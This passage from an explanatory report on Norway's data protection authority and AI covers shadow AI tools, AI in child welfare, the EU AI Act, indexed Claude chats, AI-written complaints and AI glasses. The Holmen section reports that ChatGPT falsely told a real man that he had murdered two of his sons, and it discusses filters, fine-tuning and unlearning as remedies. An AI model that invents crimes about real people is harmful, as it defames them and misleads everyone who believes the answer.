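The school inspection concerned tools that someone at the school had chosen to use in class, but employers have also discovered AI tools that they did not know their staff were using, a practice known as shadow AI. Datatilsynet estimated that it received 30 to 40 breach notifications about uncontrolled AI agents between summer 2025 and summer 2026 (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Advarer om ukontrollert KI-bruk i kommunene*). An agent is an AI program that can carry out tasks on its own, though many of the cases the authority's staff described involved simpler tools that transcribe meetings or summarise text in a browser.

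Forty notifications is about one per cent of what Datatilsynet receives in a year. The true number of incidents is probably much higher, because an organisation can only report what it has discovered. "The problem is that the organisation does not know how AI is being used," said Eirik Gulbrandsen, a special adviser at Datatilsynet.

His colleague Sara Rossebø described how the meeting app Read AI spreads. One participant in a Teams meeting uses it without telling the others. After the meeting, everyone receives an e-mail with the recording and transcript. Those who click through become users and bring the app to their next meetings. Rossebø compared this to a virus. The app records who says what, how much each person talks, and their tone of voice. Gulbrandsen gave the example of a conversation about a child welfare case, which participants would not want to share with an outside company.

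A 2025 breach at the University of Oslo was at first a minor case involving 59 users of Read AI. It then emerged that about 17,000 employees and students could give outside suppliers access without the university's approval. This does not mean that their data leaked. Removing the 59 accounts would not have solved the university's main problem, which was the setting that let employees and students grant this access.

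AI tools can also reach an employer's data through the browser. An extension can in principle read everything the browser displays, copy it and send it on. One organisation reported that the free Copilot built into Microsoft's Edge browser could analyse documents in its case and archive system. Rossebø said employees believe they can use this version anywhere because it appears on their screen, even where the employer has not assessed the risk. Staff may therefore use the free Copilot on the same documents for which their employer has spent months assessing the paid one.

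Datatilsynet's advice on these cases is mostly technical:

- Block unapproved meeting apps, and e-mails from their domains, centrally.
- Let only a meeting's hosts admit participants in Teams.
- Stop employees from installing outside applications without central approval.
- Keep Copilot out of the browser through security settings, and check what each Microsoft update changes.

It also recommends internal guidelines and training, but the Oslo case suggests that employers should start with the settings, because a guideline would have depended on 17,000 people remembering not to click.

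### Child welfare and the cost of compliance

In October 2026, Datatilsynet concluded that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can use AI in child welfare (Blom, 2026, *Historisk KI-gjennomgang*). Few municipal services handle more sensitive information. Erlend Methi, the authority's legal director, hoped the project report would help other municipalities considering AI.

The conclusion contrasts with the Copilot report, in which Datatilsynet advised against using Copilot for tasks centred on people, but the two are compatible because the 2024 advice was about a general assistant with access to nearly everything. By the standards Datatilsynet set then, a child welfare service would need a defined task, a legal basis that covers sensitive data, and caseworkers with the time and competence to correct what the tool writes. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions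 that significantly affect someone, and Datatilsynet has warned that involving a caseworker who relies blindly on the machine's assessment may not be enough to satisfy this rule. Using the tool to write up a conversation is therefore much easier to defend than using it to advise on whether a child should live at home.

Other municipalities cannot simply adopt the conclusion, since each must assess its own data and tasks. But many have reason to try. In Ullensaker, 23 per cent of the child welfare staff left in 2025, and the municipality hopes that help from AI will persuade more staff to stay, according to Kommunal Rapport's *Nesten én av fire sluttet i barnevernet i Akershus-kommune i fjor* (2026). Delay does harm here too, including to children in contact with the service when their caseworkers keep changing.

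NTNU is a large technical university and worked directly with Datatilsynet, but its DPIA still fell short. A municipality with one overworked IT adviser can hardly be expected to do better when it has to assess hundreds of tasks separately. This is the best argument for the view that privacy rules slow down AI in the public sector and stand in the way of the government's goal for 2030. Datatilsynet admits that separate assessments can sound burdensome, but argues that an organisation that skips them will probably break the rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation.

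Coll also says municipalities should share the work of assessing digital tools. After the school inspection, in which 28 municipalities asked for a central support service, she said the authority had called for national coordination "for many years". Datatilsynet sees little point in every municipality assessing the same learning tool. In autumn 2025 the Directorate for Education and Training and Sikt, the education sector's IT provider, began setting up a support service. KS, the municipalities' association, has been working on a national DPIA for Microsoft 365, and Datatilsynet has met with the project team several times.

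In effect, the authority accepts one part of the criticism, that municipalities are wasting effort on duplicate assessments. A national service could examine a supplier's contract and settings once for everyone, but it could not find out who has access to the personnel folder at Kari's school. Judging by the Copilot project, this local work takes much of the time. Municipalities would need to do it for security even if they never bought an AI tool.

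### Norway's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, will add to these duties. Norway is to adopt it through the EEA Agreement, but Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported that Norway had no law in place when further EU requirements were due in August 2026. By then the EU had amended the Act and postponed some of its safety requirements. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reported that the Norwegian government opened a consultation on those amendments on 30 October. Digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen said the amendments would simplify requirements and create more opportunities to test products. According to the ministry's consultation paper, the EU postponed the requirements because technical standards, guidance and national supervision were delayed.

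One of the clearest changes for employers will be a ban, with some exceptions, on using AI to interpret employees' emotions. Funderud (2026) wrote in *Nye KI-regler* in October that the ban was coming to Norway soon. Most public bodies that use systems the Act classes as high-risk will also have to assess the consequences for people's fundamental rights, much as in a DPIA. Datatilsynet has not decided whether Copilot is high-risk.

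Under the plan the government presented in March 2025, Datatilsynet will have a central role but share the work with Nkom (the communications authority), Digdir (the digitalisation agency) and other market supervisors. Datatilsynet, Nkom and Digdir are setting up a separate regulatory sandbox for AI within KI Norge, a national centre for responsible AI, and have been working out which of them should advise on what. Until the Norwegian law takes effect, Datatilsynet supervises employers' use of AI under the rules it already enforces, chiefly the GDPR.

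## From 2025: false answers, training on users' posts and a surge of complaints

### The Holmen complaint

In March 2025, Datatilsynet received a complaint about a false answer from ChatGPT. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual from Trondheim, had asked the chatbot who he was. The answer was that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he had received a 21-year sentence for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

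Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime. But he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025). noyb is a campaign group in Vienna that brings privacy cases on people's behalf. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen said he was most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it.

noyb relied on a single principle, accuracy. It asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data, and suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and received what noyb calls a "template-answer".

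OpenAI said publicly that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The Decoder reported that the company was still reviewing the case. By then ChatGPT searched the web when asked about a person, and noyb accepted that the chatbot no longer called Holmen a murderer.

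noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It complained only about OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model. A LinkedIn search had turned up just 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer roles. Even if the Irish company took some of the decisions, noyb wrote, Holmen could choose which of two joint controllers to pursue. That argument has a gap. The GDPR does let people claim their rights from either controller, but this doesn't settle which authority leads the case.

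Datatilsynet confirmed receipt the same day and sent updates in April and May. By 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, according to noyb's case log. The log still listed the case as pending in about November 2026, some twenty months after the filing. noyb had filed an earlier complaint in Austria in April 2024 because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. That complaint also went to the Irish authority, reaching its complaint-handling unit in January 2025, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records.

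The Holmen case could also end without a ruling. When the Data Protection Commission settled the Dutch complainant's access request to OpenAI, it wrote that such complaints are "particularly suitable for amicable resolution" if there is an obvious solution and the company cooperates. ChatGPT has already stopped repeating the story, so OpenAI could argue there is little left to resolve. A settlement might satisfy Holmen, but it would not establish what the accuracy principle requires of a chatbot.

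### Why a false answer is hard to correct

OpenAI has no file on Holmen that someone could correct, as Kari's municipality could if it had the wrong date of birth for her. ChatGPT made up the story about the pond as it wrote it, and the only record of it is the saved conversation. OpenAI can delete the conversation, but that would not change the model.

One remedy is a filter, a separate program that stops an answer when a certain name or claim appears. According to noyb, OpenAI said in the date-of-birth case that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. A filter is quick to add, but a question that describes Holmen without naming him may get past it, and a filter on his name would also block true statements about him and answers about other people with the same name.

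noyb objects that a company with a filter is merely hiding false information that it still processes internally. This is more convincing for the date of birth, if the model reliably produces the same wrong date, than for Holmen. A model that invents a crime on one occasion may not contain that crime in any meaningful sense. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 leaves room for both views. Under it, a developer cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and has to assess how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it.

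With web search, ChatGPT fetches pages about the person and bases its answer on them, so the answer can change overnight without retraining. This helped Holmen. But it only works if ChatGPT runs the search and the pages are accurate, and there may be very few pages about someone like Kari.

Fine-tuning, which noyb requested, changes the model itself. The developer trains it on further examples until it answers correctly or says it doesn't know. Researchers have also developed ways to edit the settings most closely tied to a single fact, and to make a model "unlearn" selected material. These methods can make a false answer much rarer, but it is harder to show that no wording of the question will bring it back, or that the change has not damaged other answers.

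noyb says that only retraining the entire model would give Holmen certainty. One of its reasons is sound: by default, ChatGPT's users supply new training data through their conversations, so the false story could end up in the text for a later model. But as far as anyone knows, the story was in no text to begin with. A new model trained on perfectly clean text could still invent a crime for him.

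With these remedies, a developer can now correct many of the answers that people see. This qualifies a 2023 warning by Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet that a developer who is careless with its training data is "stuck" with the errors. Judin was talking about disputed claims copied from web forums, and nobody can yet reliably remove those from a finished model and prove that they are gone. But cleaner training data would not have prevented the false answer about Holmen.

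The GDPR requires a controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. As the available remedies improve, it becomes harder for a company to argue that it could do nothing reasonable. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, said a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. He is probably right about the law, since the duty concerns the data itself and the GDPR has no exception for controllers who admit that their data may be wrong. It is still unclear whether correct answers are enough or the model itself must also be correct.

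### Training on users' posts

Social media companies already have what Kari has posted and know which account it came from, whereas OpenAI had to collect her forum post from the open web. According to Datatilsynet, training on such posts began in earnest in 2025, when services including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn started using their users' content to train AI assistants. X had begun earlier, using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok. The Irish authority took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected that summer.

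Meta had planned to start the training in 2024. noyb filed complaints, hoping that a national authority would use the urgent procedure, as Datatilsynet had done against Meta's advertising the year before. Meta then postponed the training. According to noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the Austrian authority refused the request that August, because individuals have no right to demand an urgent procedure and Meta had already stopped, and forwarded the complaint to Ireland.

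When the training went ahead in 2025, many people contacted Datatilsynet about it. Datatilsynet gave the companies its comments through the Irish authority. In her signed statement for the year, Coll wrote that concern about the large technology companies had grown, especially over AI training, and that Datatilsynet had followed this up in the EDPB. Datatilsynet's staff took part in about 150 meetings of the EDPB and its expert groups in 2025. Datatilsynet gives no example of a change the companies made because of its comments.

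It also published guidance for users on what the training involves and how to opt out. LinkedIn and X users can switch off a setting, while Facebook and Instagram users can submit an objection form.

An opt-out tied to an account does not cover what other people post about its owner. If a colleague posts a picture from a staff party and writes that Kari had too much to drink, Kari's opt-out does not apply, because the post belongs to the colleague's account. The filter that OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant would also miss a post that only mentions "Kari at the school".

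### Claude conversations in Google's results

A chatbot conversation that a user shares with only a few people can also become public. In July 2026, Reddit users showed how to find shared conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reported that at least 200 appeared, some containing CVs and health details.

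The incident affected only conversations for which users had created a link, not private ones. According to *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026), Anthropic said it had not given search engines a list of the links, which suggests that users had posted them publicly. The links later seemed to have disappeared from Google.

Another reason was that two technical instructions for the shared pages conflicted, according to *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026). A "noindex" instruction is meant to keep a page out of Google's results, but Google has to open the page to read it. Anthropic's robots.txt file disallowed Google from opening the pages, so Google could list an address it had found elsewhere without seeing the request to leave it out.

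Mehammer (2026) reports in *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle*, under a headline quoting the words "unfortunately no surprise", that Datatilsynet thought Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. There had been a warning the summer before, when some users of Meta's AI app unknowingly published conversations to a public feed. If the noindex instruction was there from the start, Anthropic had foreseen the risk and then disabled its own protection. Users who posted their links in public also bear some responsibility, but many people would expect a shared link to reach only those who see it where it was posted.

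### Complaints written with chatbots

Chatbots have also changed the authority's own work. Complaints from individuals rose from 591 in 2023 to 902 in 2024 and 1,848 in 2025. Datatilsynet counted four complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. By December 2025, nearly half of all complaints were written this way, according to *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (Mehammer, 2026).

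In her statement for 2025, Coll wrote that AI increases the volume of complaints and often makes their texts more complex, so they tend to require more resources. She quoted a colleague: "It doesn't feel like helping a human being, but like helping a machine."

Datatilsynet says a typical AI-written complaint cites many legal provisions, some of them irrelevant or even nonexistent. Yet the complaint can be so general that caseworkers struggle to tell what happened, which use of data it concerns, and whether the person has contacted the organisation. Datatilsynet sees a considerable risk that complaints will eventually tie up all its legal and technical staff. Minor cases that it must handle already take time from inspections and guidance.

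People are also using rights they have had since 2018. Datatilsynet assumes that language models have made it easier for people to learn that they can complain and to write the complaint. Someone without a lawyer can use a chatbot to write a letter about an ignored request in minutes. The subjects of the complaints have hardly changed. The largest group still concerns customer and membership data, and many others concern health information that went astray or cameras around people's homes. This suggests that chatbots mostly help people with familiar problems, although it doesn't show how many of their complaints are justified.

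AI is not the only cause of the increase. The ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, cites greater awareness of privacy rights and the online complaint form that Datatilsynet introduced in spring 2024. Complaints have nearly doubled in Sweden in recent years. The Irish authority, which now has Holmen's case, received 45 per cent more complaints in 2025, many of them AI-generated, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*.

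Datatilsynet received an average of 75 complaints a month in 2024 and 154 in 2025, an increase of 79. AI-written complaints rose by 50 between May 2024 and May 2025. If May was a typical month, chatbots cannot explain the whole increase, even if none of the people who used them would have complained otherwise. But staff may have failed to recognise some AI-written complaints, and the share of complaints written with AI was much higher by December.

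It is unclear how AI-written complaints have affected waiting times. Datatilsynet says they contribute to longer processing, but it also says its general processing time fell in 2025 thanks to standard texts, sorting cases by difficulty and other measures. In September 2025 Norway's parliamentary ombud found reason to doubt that the authority had handled its oldest cases properly, according to Sivilombudet's *Eget tiltak* (2025). The ombud was partly following up a statement from 8 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, so concern about Datatilsynet's case handling predates the AI-written complaints.

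### AI glasses and the case for a ban

In July 2026, Coll called for considering a halt to sales of AI glasses, which have a camera and a microphone built into an ordinary-looking frame. This went further than anything she is known to have proposed for chatbots. The Socialist Left Party's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, and the AI researcher Inga Strümke had already called for a ban on Meta's glasses, and Finn Myrstad of Forbrukerrådet, the Consumer Council, had wanted the government to examine the idea, according to Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet* (2026).

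Datatilsynet's own guidance that summer was milder. It mostly relied on people to behave well, for example by telling those nearby before recording and by not filming intimate situations, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Coll objected that shops were selling the glasses before the rules on uses such as facial recognition were in place. Teknisk Ukeblad's headline said that parliament should stop the sales, which was stronger than her own wording.

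Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, had refused to examine a ban on smart glasses. On 11 August, in Digi.no's *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026), she argued for rules that protect people whether they are filmed with glasses, a phone or a spy camera. Her argument has some force, because a ban on one product would not cover the next. The following day Coll contradicted an opinion three ministers had published. She said existing laws were written with other challenges in mind and were not sufficient for smart glasses, according to MLex's *Smart glasses need specific regulation, Norwegian privacy regulator says* (2026).

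That month Tung also announced that she wanted stricter rules and an expert group, according to Digi.no's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*. She left the government in September. Her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, said he would consider a ban after all, possibly with exceptions for blind people, and would have an expert group assess it, according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*. In October Forbrukerrådet asked the country's opticians to stop selling the glasses while the authorities decide whether they should be legal, according to Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026).

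Coll has not published a general test for when a technology deserves a ban. Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification* reports that in October 2025 her authority called for a national ban in a related field, remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their participation and usually at a distance. In both cases the people at risk are bystanders, who may never know that a device has recorded or recognised them and so have no chance to object.

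Supervising smart glasses afterwards would also be difficult, because someone who wears them for private purposes is often outside the GDPR altogether. By contrast, an employer that introduces Copilot is a controller, and Datatilsynet can order it to change its settings or stop using it. Individual cases would probably resemble disputes over neighbours' cameras, about which the authority received 109 complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. These disputes often come down to one person's word against another's. It is hard to prove whether a camera also records sound, and glasses, which move around, leave even less evidence.

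Coll therefore seems readiest to consider a ban when bystanders cannot protect themselves and her authority could do little for them later. People whose posts are scraped cannot protect themselves either, since Kari didn't know that anyone had copied hers, yet Datatilsynet sought no ban there. But authorities can investigate an AI company as a controller, and OpenAI had trained its models before the debate began. A pause in sales works only while few people own the product, which may explain why Coll was in a hurry.
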